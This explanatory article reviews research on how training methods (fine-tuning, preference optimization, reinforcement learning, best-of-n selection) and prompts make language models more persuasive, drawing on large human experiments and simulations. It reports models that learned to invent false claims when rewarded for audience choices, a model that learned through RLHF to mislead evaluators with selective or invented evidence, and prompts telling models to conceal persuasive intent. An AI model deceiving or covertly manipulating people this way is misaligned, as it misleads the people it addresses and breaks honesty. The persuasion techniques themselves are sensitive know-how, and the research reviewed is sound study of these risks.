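# How training and prompting make language models more persuasive

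## What does making a language model more persuasive involve, and how is it measured?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. In controlled experiments, arguments written by these models have shifted people's opinions on political questions, sometimes as much as human-written arguments do. Researchers therefore want to know what makes one model more persuasive than another.

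A company can train a bigger model on more text and expect its persuasiveness to rise along with its other abilities. A developer can also keep the size fixed and change the model's behaviour by training it further, filtering its replies or giving it better instructions. This second approach is far cheaper, and it is open to people who could never afford to build a large model. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in Science in December 2025, is the biggest test of both approaches. It reports three UK experiments with 76,977 participants.

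### From raw text to a model that argues

One position in the first of those experiments was that the UK should invest in high-speed rail between distant cities rather than in local transport. Suppose someone wants a model that persuades people of that view.

A model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text (a "token") across trillions of tokens. Researchers measure the scale of pre-training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers also called weights. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B took about a fiftieth of that.

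A model that has only been pre-trained persuades poorly. Given a question about rail, it may simply continue with more questions, because some web pages list one question after another. Post-training, which is any training after pre-training, teaches it to answer. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, Hackenburg and colleagues did this step themselves, training every model on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. For commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, they had to rely on the developer's post-training, which is undisclosed and, as far as outsiders know, does not aim at persuasion.

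Persuasion methods come on top of all this. Some alter the weights again. Others leave the weights alone and intervene when the model replies.

### Methods that change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen examples. For the rail advocate, these might be past conversations in which a model moved its listener further than expected. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

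$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the example reply, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model assigns the example reply a higher probability. The formula doesn't distinguish the parts that made the reply persuasive from the rest, so the model learns to imitate the greeting and the sentence length along with the argument.

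Preference optimization supplies a contrast. Each training item holds two texts on the same subject, a better and a worse one, and the model learns to favour the better kind. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, built their pairs from a dataset in which people had rated a claim before and after reading an argument for it. They scored each argument by the later rating minus the earlier one, then paired arguments for the same claim whose scores lay more than two points apart. Applied to rail, an argument that raised a reader's support by three points would beat one that left its reader where she was. (Different readers may have produced the two scores, so some "winners" probably owe their place to an easily moved reader.)

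Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), minimises

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

averaged over the pairs. The first term records how much likelier the winning text *y<sub>w</sub>* has become since this stage of training began, with *p*<sub>ref</sub> standing for the model at the start. The second does the same for the losing text *y<sub>l</sub>*. Training pushes the gap between them towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ). With τ at 0.5, one of the values Dalmiere and colleagues tried, the target is 1, which means that the winner's probability relative to the loser's should grow by a factor of about 2.7. Overshooting counts as an error too. The better-known variant, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), sets no such target, and its loss keeps falling as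 the gap widens.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, such as a case for high-speed rail. A scoring system assigns each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward replies more likely. The model can therefore learn an approach that no training example contained. That approach may also score well without persuading people, so the choice of reward source is critical.

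### Methods that leave the weights alone

One such method, best-of-*n* selection, generates *n* candidate replies at each turn of the conversation and sends only the one that a second model scores highest. This second model, called the reward model, is trained to predict how much a reply will persuade the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues used 12 candidates per turn in one experiment and 20 in another.

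They call best-of-*n* selection "reward modeling" and group it with SFT under "persuasion post-training". Readers can easily confuse this with reinforcement learning, which often uses a reward model too. But best-of-*n* selection does not train the writing model, so without the reward model, the rail advocate is exactly as persuasive as it was before selection was added.

The easiest way to make a model more persuasive is to change its instructions. In the Science study, every persuading model's prompt began by naming the position to argue for and telling the model not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. A strategy prompt then told the model how to persuade, for instance by presenting facts and evidence, telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The basic prompt, used for comparison, only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. A prompt can also include facts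 about the listener, such as her age, her party and her stated reasons for doubting high-speed rail. This is called personalization, and developers can build it into fine-tuning and reward models too.

All of these methods can be combined. For example, a fine-tuned model can follow a strategy prompt to draft several candidate responses, and a reward model can then choose among them. Researchers therefore have to vary the methods independently before they can attribute a gain to any one of them.

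### Attitude before, attitude after

To test whether these methods work, researchers usually measure people's attitudes before and after a conversation with a model. In the Science study, each participant first rated an assigned position on three scales from 0 to 100: how far they supported it, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. Participants then explained their views in writing. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued for the position or, in the control group, to chat with one about an unpolitical topic such as dogs, office work or phones. The persuasive conversations could last from two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions.

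Researchers include a control group because people often answer the same question differently the second time, whatever happens in between. They may have set the slider carelessly at first, or reconsidered after writing out their reasons. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across both groups. The persuasive effect is the treated group's average attitude afterwards minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp) of the scale. Researchers usually also adjust for starting attitudes to make the estimate more precise.

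An invented example shows what the number includes and leaves out. Five people talk with the rail advocate. Five comparable people chat about dogs instead, and their average support for high-speed rail rises from 50 to 51. The table shows two ways the first group might respond.

| Participant | Before | After, if everyone moves a little | After, if two people move a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 30 | 20 |
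| Ben | 35 | 45 | 60 |
| Chloe | 45 | 55 | 70 |
| Dev | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Ed | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The effect is 60 − 51 = 9pp in both cases. In the first, all five people shifted, but only Chloe went from opposing the policy to supporting it. In the second, two people changed sides and the other three did not move. An effect of 9pp therefore does not mean that 9% of listeners changed their minds, and the average alone is not enough to work out what share did.

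The average effect also depends on participants' initial views. Ed began at 90, so his score could rise by at most ten points. Across the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4pp for all participants and 15.2pp for those who initially disagreed with the position.

Other studies report results in other units, some of which can make effects sound larger than they are. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores, so a *d* of 0.3 is a difference of three tenths of a standard deviation. An odds ratio compares the odds of success in two groups. In a 2025 debate experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of success to about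 64%. Dalmiere and colleagues converted the figure to a *d* of 0.33 when planning their own experiment, and they class that effect as small to moderate.

Researchers also measure the conversation itself. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes, which would include a figure for journey times but not a remark that Britain deserves better trains. Accuracy is how correct those claims are when checked, and the Science study counts a claim as accurate if it scores above 50 out of 100.

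### Conversation against a written message

Much of the earlier research had people read a single text, so it matters whether talking adds anything. In the Science study it did, at first. Conversation moved people 2.94pp more than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 3.60pp more with GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. (The percentages attached to these gains need care. The accepted manuscript calls the first one 41% of the static message's 6.1pp effect, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

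Conversation's advantage over the written message had nearly disappeared a month later. When the researchers followed up with participants from the GPT-4o comparison, the effect of conversation had fallen from 8.80pp to 3.17pp and the effect of the written message from 6.05pp to 3.00pp. Both groups still differed from the control group, which is some evidence that participants had not merely been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Most persuasion experiments measure only the immediate effect, so a method that appears more persuasive in them may be no more persuasive after a month.

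### Three different things called persuasiveness

Studies of persuasion measure several outcomes, not only attitude change. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found studies using attitude change, support for a policy, intentions, compliance with a request and people's opinion of the message. People's opinion of the message is the measure most likely to mislead. It is quick to collect because participants only have to read a text and say how convincing it seems, with no earlier measurement of their attitudes and no control group.

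Ratings of a text's persuasiveness are also a poor guide to whether it changed anyone's mind. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, report a relatively weak link between the perceived and actual effectiveness of arguments. A committed opponent of high-speed rail can call a text eloquent and still oppose high-speed rail. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) also raises this possibility about such ratings.

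Stance changes and participants' ratings can rank persuasive tactics differently. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the model's appeals to real organisations and sources had the highest rate of changed stances, 83%, but participants rated its personal stories as the most persuasive. The sample was only 73 people, all of whom had reported a change of opinion, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the tactic works on people in general. Still, a developer who trained a model on the ratings rather than the stance changes would have taught it to tell personal stories instead of citing sources.

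Experimenters can measure persuasion with a simulated audience instead of people. For example, one language model argues for high-speed rail, another plays a sceptical voter, and the experimenter records whether the "voter" is persuaded. This is useful for reinforcement learning, which may need many thousands of scored conversations. Some simulators do more than prompt a model to play a role. The one in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) splits each message into separate claims and updates explicit probabilities that represent the listener's beliefs before composing a reply.

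Simulated listeners may not be persuaded by the same things as people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) studies how the two diverge by giving models arguments that people had already judged and comparing the models' belief changes with those the people had confirmed. In an earlier experiment by Breum and colleagues, described in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), one model argued about climate change with another playing a sceptic. People gave factual knowledge more weight than the simulated sceptic did. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, but if the pattern is general, a rail advocate trained against such a sceptic would learn to use too few facts and would be less persuasive to actual voters.

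A reward model's scores are predictions, like a simulated listener's responses, but they can be based on data from real people. The reward model in the Science study learned from 56,283 conversations with people whose attitudes the researchers had recorded before and after. The evidence that its scores were useful came from new participants, who talked with a model whose replies were selected using those scores and then reported their own attitudes on the slider.

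## Can reinforcement learning produce a more persuasive model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes what a model writes, whereas best-of-*n* selection only chooses among replies the model would have written anyway. In simulations, RL has made small models considerably more persuasive, and in a large field test, an RL-trained model wrote adverts that drew more clicks on Facebook. Researchers know much less about whether RL makes a model better at changing people's attitudes, because they have mostly trained and tested these models on other language models.

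### The training loop

To train the high-speed rail advocate with RL, a developer usually has it try to persuade a simulated voter and rewards each attempt based on, for example, how much the voter's stated support rises. Training updates the advocate's weights to make high-scoring arguments more likely, while the voter's weights stay fixed. This repeats over thousands of attempts.

The usual objective is to maximise

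$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where *r* is the reward, π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before RL began. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart in the probabilities they give to words, and β sets the price of drifting. This discourages the model from sliding into strange text that happens to earn a high score.

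Two algorithms recur in work on persuasion. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how much each update can change the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes several attempts at the same task and compares each one with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the advocate holds four conversations with the same voter. It gets a reward of 3 if she agrees and −1 if she ends undecided. She agrees once and stays undecided three times, so the average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. The successful conversation gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. GRPO then makes the advocate's words in the successful conversation more likely and its words in the others less likely.

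### One score, many sentences

In this example, every word of the successful conversation gets the same credit. Perhaps the advocate persuaded the voter by asking what worried her and then answering with figures on construction costs. The greeting and any weak argument she ignored still get as much credit as that answer. These errors tend to cancel over enough conversations, since weak arguments also appear in failed ones, but the model needs far more practice to learn this way.

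If all four conversations in a group end undecided, the model learns nothing from them, because each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in a growing share of groups when they rewarded only a conversation's outcome.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training on short exchanges, where only a few sentences could have changed the listener's mind. They can also measure the listener's opinion after every turn. This is easy when the listener is a program, but a person would notice being asked the same question repeatedly.

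### Small models against simulated listeners

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses a framework from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender decides which information to reveal to a receiver who updates her beliefs rationally. During training, the sender writes a message and the receiver picks one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The sender's reward is how much the receiver's choice improves on the one her starting beliefs would have produced.

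Cheng and You used Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, as the sender and Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. They trained on about 2,700 claims and arguments drawn mostly from online debates. Before training, three rounds of argument moved the receiver by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale. After training with either PPO or GRPO, three rounds moved it by 0.38 points, but a single message still had almost no effect.

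The gains carried over to listeners that were not used in the sender's training. PPO raised the sender's effect on Mistral-7B from 1.34 to 1.67 points and its effect on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.80 to 0.86. Larger models with no persuasion training still moved the original listener much more than the trained sender did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it by 1.04 points, and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, moved it by 1.27.

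*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) instead scored the listener after every turn. It asked the listener to rate both the claim and its opposite, because language models sometimes agree with both, and combined the ratings into an agreement score, expressed here from 0 to 100. When a turn raises agreement, the reward is the rise divided by the distance left to 100. A rise from 25 to 37.5 gives a reward of 0.17 (12.5/75), while an equal rise from 75 to 87.5 gives 0.5 (12.5/25). The reward therefore favors strengthening the agreement of a listener who already leans toward the persuader's position.

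Some persuaders also received a rough estimate of the listener's views. The persuader lists three objections the listener might hold, and a small separate classifier estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each. The objections and estimates then go into the persuader's prompt. The table shows how much agreement rose over three turns by each side, averaged across three sets of topics. All the RL persuaders were trained only against Qwen2.5-7B.

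| Starting model | Listener | Untrained | After RL | After RL with the listener's likely objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

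RL helped in five of the six pairings, while supervised fine-tuning on the models' own successful conversations added less than a point on average. The Qwen persuader had to learn through RL how to use the information about objections. Without RL, it scored 8.2 with that information and 8.4 without it.

In the remaining pairing, RL made the Qwen persuader about five points less persuasive to Phi-4. The persuader had also begun to repeat itself, with up to 12% of its eight-word sequences recurring from one turn to the next, despite a repetition penalty in the reward. When Han and colleagues extended the conversations to ten turns, the persuader's effect levelled off and then declined, and the version with information about objections finished more than ten points ahead.

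These two studies reached opposite results when comparing a trained small model with a very large one, although both trained Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. In Cheng and You's experiment, the trained model moved the listener less than a third as far as DeepSeek-R1 did. In Han and colleagues' experiment, it moved the listener more than twice as far, 17.7 points against 8.3. Han and colleagues told the listener to start out opposed, measured its agreement differently and trained on turns within longer conversations. Any of these choices could explain the reversal. Until someone tests them separately, Han and colleagues' result shows only that a 3-billion-parameter model can beat a frontier model under their test conditions.

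### Reading the listener's beliefs

Liu and colleagues looked for the credit inside the listener. After each of its replies, their program copies the conversation so far and puts three yes/no questions to the copy: has the persuader understood my worries, is the persuader being persuasive, and am I more open to the proposal than before? The program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and then deletes the copy, so the questions never affect the conversation. The belief score *B* is the average of P(yes) − P(no) over the three questions, and the reward for turn *t* is

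$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

If the average probability of "yes" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and "no" takes up the rest, the belief *B* goes from −0.4 to 0.2 and the reward for that turn is 0.3. Each turn gets credit only for belief changes from that point on. Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to half the net change in *B*, so the persuader gains nothing by making the listener waver.

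Liu and colleagues also rewarded the persuader for the outcome, from 3 for full agreement to −3 for refusal, and for its strategy, as rated by a second model. They trained Qwen3-4B against Qwen3-14B and tested it on 120 new scenarios, such as a hospital executive asking a senior doctor to give up the treatment protocol he had helped to pioneer. The listener fully agreed in 52.5% of the scenarios, compared with 35.8% for an otherwise identical persuader trained without the belief rewards and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best untrained model in the comparison.

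Training on belief rewards alone produced full agreement in only 19.2% of conversations. The listener became more receptive, but the rewards did little to train the persuader to turn that into a commitment. Doubling the weight on the belief rewards also lowered the success rate, to 30.0% at best. Liu and colleagues trained one model at each weight, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of these differences, though a gap of 20 conversations in 120 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

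The trained persuader also beat the untrained ones on two listeners it had not trained against, winning full agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time on half of the scenarios. It opened most conversations by asking about the listener's concerns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. Liu and colleagues say RL produced this pattern without any explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation. But every persuader's prompt advised it to diagnose first, and the researchers concede in an appendix that success partly measures how well a model follows that advice.

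The listener also followed written instructions, including some designed to make it permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader had used more than twice without progress. The instructions draw on established psychology, but the experimenters chose the thresholds. A persuader can score well by learning the simulation's rules, which may differ from how people respond.

### Side effects on honesty

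Rewarding a model for persuading people does not by itself encourage it to be truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured how training models on an audience's choices affects false claims. Their method is related to PPO and GRPO but simpler. A model writes two sales pitches for the same product, 20 simulated customers each choose one, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the pitch that the majority chose. In a second version, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated the experiment with election messages and social media posts, and they told the models to stay truthful in all three settings.

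The next table gives the results for the version with comments. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself. GPT-4o judged whether each message contained false claims by comparing it with the original product description, biography or news article.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
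| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common after training in five of six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so training did not penalize the model for inventing details.

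The paper's abstract pairs some gains in persuasion with rises in deception that came from different models. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods, and the model with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. On social media, the 7.5% gain in engagement and the 188.6% rise in disinformation do come from the same trained model. Disinformation there rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

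Training on an audience's choices can make a model less honest, but how much depends on what that audience rewards. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and other demographics instead of by biography, training still made the models more successful. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still rose by nearly a fifth on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose by an average of 9%, compared with 71% when the audience was described by biography.

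### Training on human behaviour

Advertising platforms can train models without simulated listeners because they already record what millions of people do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that rewrites advertisers' text. Advertisers had often tested several wordings of the same advert with the same image and target audience. Jiang and colleagues paired these wordings and trained a reward model to predict which one in each pair had the higher click-through rate (clicks per view). They then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for length because the adverts kept getting longer.

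For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either an advert-writing model trained with RL or the earlier version it started from, which had only learned to imitate good adverts. This comparison isolates the effect of RL well. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the RL-trained model (*p* = 0.03), so an advertiser who would have received 1,000 clicks would receive about 1,067 from the same number of views. Better wording may not explain the whole gain, however. Advertisers with the RL-trained model also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so having more versions to choose from could also have raised clicks.

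People can click on an advert without changing their beliefs. Some click out of curiosity or irritation, and many leave without buying anything. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. The experiment does show that training a small model, now several generations old, with RL on records of human behaviour can change how people respond outside a laboratory. Other groups are pursuing similar methods. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) rewards a text for beating the click-through rate of the human-written advert for the same item. It cites work from 2019 onwards that used RL on predicted clicks or similar measures.

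Developers more often use people's approval as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and RL trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this teaches a model to give correct answers or just convincing ones. A model based on LLaMA-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

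RLHF raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but barely improved its accuracy. When the model was wrong, the share of evaluators who believed it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. Evaluators reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Even before training, the task was hard enough that evaluators misjudged more than 40% of answers, close to the error rate of guessing. The results are two years old and come from a small model, so they don't show how often current systems mislead people.

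El and Zou hope that real users might keep a model honest because, unlike simulated users, they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. The evaluators recruited by Wen and colleagues had the passage in front of them and earned more for correct judgments, but the model still misled them more often after training. People who read an advert or a political message usually have less time and less reason to check than those evaluators did.

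### From simulated listeners to people

None of these studies randomly assigned people to talk with an RL-trained persuader and compared their attitudes afterwards with those of a control group. The case that RL can produce models that change political attitudes therefore depends on how closely simulated listeners resemble people.

Some of the human checks in this work assessed the simulated listener's behaviour rather than whether the model persuades people. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read transcripts and assess whether the listener's decisions were reasonable. Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and guess the listener's final attitude, and the experts matched the listener's own report 78% of the time. Both checks suggest that the listener's behaviour makes sense to an observer, but an observer can understand why the listener was persuaded without being persuaded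 herself. Liu and colleagues did no human evaluation and list this among their limitations.

The best direct evidence that gains with simulated customers transfer to people comes from El and Zou. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The study covered one model and one task, and it measured stated preferences rather than purchases or changes of opinion. El and Zou did not test the election messages on people.

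They also cite an unpublished 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. A model that can forecast which treatments work ought to be a useful source of reward.

Other findings point the opposite way. Cheng and You note that when Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had a model score arguments for persuasiveness in 2024, the scores did not correlate well with people's judgments. Breum and colleagues' simulated climate sceptic gave factual knowledge less weight than people did. Simulated listeners also differ widely from one another. The untrained Llama-3.2-3B moved Mistral-7B by 1.34 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 0.21 with the same kind of three-round argument, so at most one of these shifts can be close to a typical person's.

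Success with an unfamiliar simulated listener is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model will persuade people. Language models learn from overlapping text and may share preferences that people lack. El and Zou raise the possibility that a simulated audience favours a trained model's messages only because they match the audience's own style. A model that exploited such a preference would persuade many simulated listeners without becoming more persuasive to people.

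RL is also a harder test of a simulator than forecasting is. The survey experiments that GPT-4 predicted used treatments that researchers had written without reference to GPT-4. RL instead trains a persuader over thousands of attempts to produce whatever the simulated listener scores highly, including arguments that the listener overrates. The simulator's predictions can therefore correlate highly with actual effects for ordinary arguments but not for the arguments that training produces. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits this problem but cannot remove it. The Qwen persuader's rewards rose throughout its training against Qwen2.5-7B, so its developer could not have told from them that it was becoming less persuasive to Phi-4.

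## Which instructions make a model more persuasive?

The instruction that worked best overall was to present facts and evidence. Models told to listen first, or to appeal to the listener's moral values, persuaded people less than models that chose their own approach. This evidence is better than the evidence on reinforcement learning, because researchers have compared instructions on tens of thousands of people instead of simulated listeners. Anyone who can open a chatbot can also give it new instructions, without the access to a model's weights or a company's training service that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need.

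### The eight prompts

In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the persuading model one of eight prompts for each conversation.

| Prompt | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, data and research that the listener is unlikely to know |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views and reflect them back before arguing |
| Storytelling | Tell short, emotional stories about particular people |
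| Norms | Show that similar or respected people support the position |
| Moral reframing | Find out the listener's moral values and show that the position upholds them |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate, combining many kinds of argument and rebutting objections |
| Mixture | Switch freely among the six strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as it can |

Each of the six single-strategy prompts gives the model the role of a canvasser who specialises in that strategy, along with a list of tactics, and requires it to keep to the strategy throughout. Some of these prompts were more persuasive than the basic prompt, which has no role or list, and others were less persuasive. This suggests that the extra detail does not by itself make a model more persuasive.

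However, the researchers tested only one wording of each strategy, so a different storytelling prompt might have done better. The information prompt also includes instructions to use analogies, answer common misconceptions and rely on logic instead of emotional appeals, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these tactics.

### The ranking, and where it changes

Averaged across the experiments, the information prompt had a persuasive effect of 10.60 percentage points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The next table gives each strategy's difference from the basic prompt in percentage points. The overall column is an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates.

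| Prompt | Overall | Experiment 1, first chat | Experiment 1, second chat | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +1.41 | +2.65 | +2.05 | +2.81 |
| Mixture | +1.37 | +1.29 | +0.86 | +1.73 | +1.87 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.97 | +1.11 | +0.72 | +1.16 |
| Norms | +0.04 | +0.54 | +0.21 | +0.32 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.64 | +0.75 | +0.32 | −0.80 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 |
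| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 |

A negative number here means the model persuaded people less than it did with the basic prompt, not that it put them off the position. Subtracting 1.53 from the basic prompt's 8.34pp suggests deep canvassing still moved people by nearly 7pp compared with the control group.

The mixture prompt contained the whole information strategy and five others, but it made models less persuasive than the information strategy alone did. Either the models chose poorly among the strategies, or stories and moral appeals left less room for evidence.

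Information ranked first in three of the four sets of conversations. The exception was the first chat of experiment 1, where debate led by 0.56pp, a gap not much bigger than the standard error of either estimate (just under 0.5pp). That chat used 13 models, including some very small ones, and only ten political issues. The second chat used only GPT-4o and covered a much broader set of issues. Because both the models and the issues changed, the change in ranking can't be attributed to either, and it may be due to chance.

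The best and worst prompts were 6.3pp apart in experiment 3, compared with about 3pp to 3.5pp in the other sets. Experiment 3 used only commercial models (two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3). Moral reframing had a lower estimate than the basic prompt every time, but the difference was statistically significant only in this experiment. More capable models may carry out any strategy more thoroughly, including a poor one. Or these models may argue better when left to choose their own approach, which could make every strategy look worse by comparison. But this second explanation can't fully explain the results, because the information prompt's advantage over the basic prompt was also largest in this experiment.

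The advantage also varied between models. The next table compares each model's persuasive effect under the information prompt with its effect under the other seven prompts combined.

| Model in experiment 3 | Other prompts | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 10.49 | 15.51 | 5.02 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.84 | 15.37 | 3.53 |
| Grok-3 | 9.00 | 11.81 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.52 | 10.37 | 1.85 |

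Hackenburg and colleagues write that the information prompt helped both GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o significantly more than it helped the older GPT-4o. In their supplement, the difference is significant for GPT-4.5 (*p* < .001) but just misses the usual .05 threshold for the newer GPT-4o (*p* = .056). A developer therefore can't expect the average gain of 2.29pp from any particular model, especially one released after the experiments ended in May 2025.

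### Did the models do as they were told?

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether models followed their strategy prompts, because results from a model that ignored its storytelling prompt would not be evidence about storytelling. They gave GPT-4o the exact instructions for each strategy and had it rate, from 0 to 100, how much each of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations used that strategy. Under every prompt, the strategy the model had been told to use received the highest average rating.

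This check has a weakness, since GPT-4o also wrote many of the conversations in the study. If GPT-4o treats reflective listening as repeating the listener's last sentence and then changing the subject, it would write conversations like that when told to canvass and later give them high marks. An experienced human canvasser might give them low marks. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the circularity, did not validate the grades against human ratings, and advise readers to treat the estimates with caution. Participants also rated how well they felt understood, and comparing those ratings across prompts would test the deep canvassing prompt without relying on a model to grade the conversations.

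The grades also show only that a strategy was present, so a conversation can earn a high mark for storytelling even if the story is dull.

Length is easier to check, because a program can count words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an attempt to make models write messages as short as those of elite human debaters, with a target of 51 words. The models followed the target only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others kept writing too little. The researchers eventually reset each model's target every day so that its average would converge on the debaters'. If models follow a word count this loosely, they may well be loose in following an instruction to validate someone's emotions while gently challenging inconsistencies.

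A model that isn't given a strategy still has to argue somehow, so how it argues under the basic prompt matters too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared an information prompt with a plain one across several companies' models. The models relied more on statistics and cited evidence under the information prompt, and more often balanced factual claims with appeals to moral values under the plain one. If the models in the Science study behaved similarly, its basic prompt already produced a blend of strategies, and each comparison measures the effect of an instruction that shifts the model away from that blend.

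### What a failed prompt can tell us

Deep canvassing came last in the Science study, but it has a good record when people do it. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that door-to-door deep canvassing durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. Both results can be true, because a chatbot following the prompt differs from a canvasser on a doorstep in several ways that could affect persuasion.

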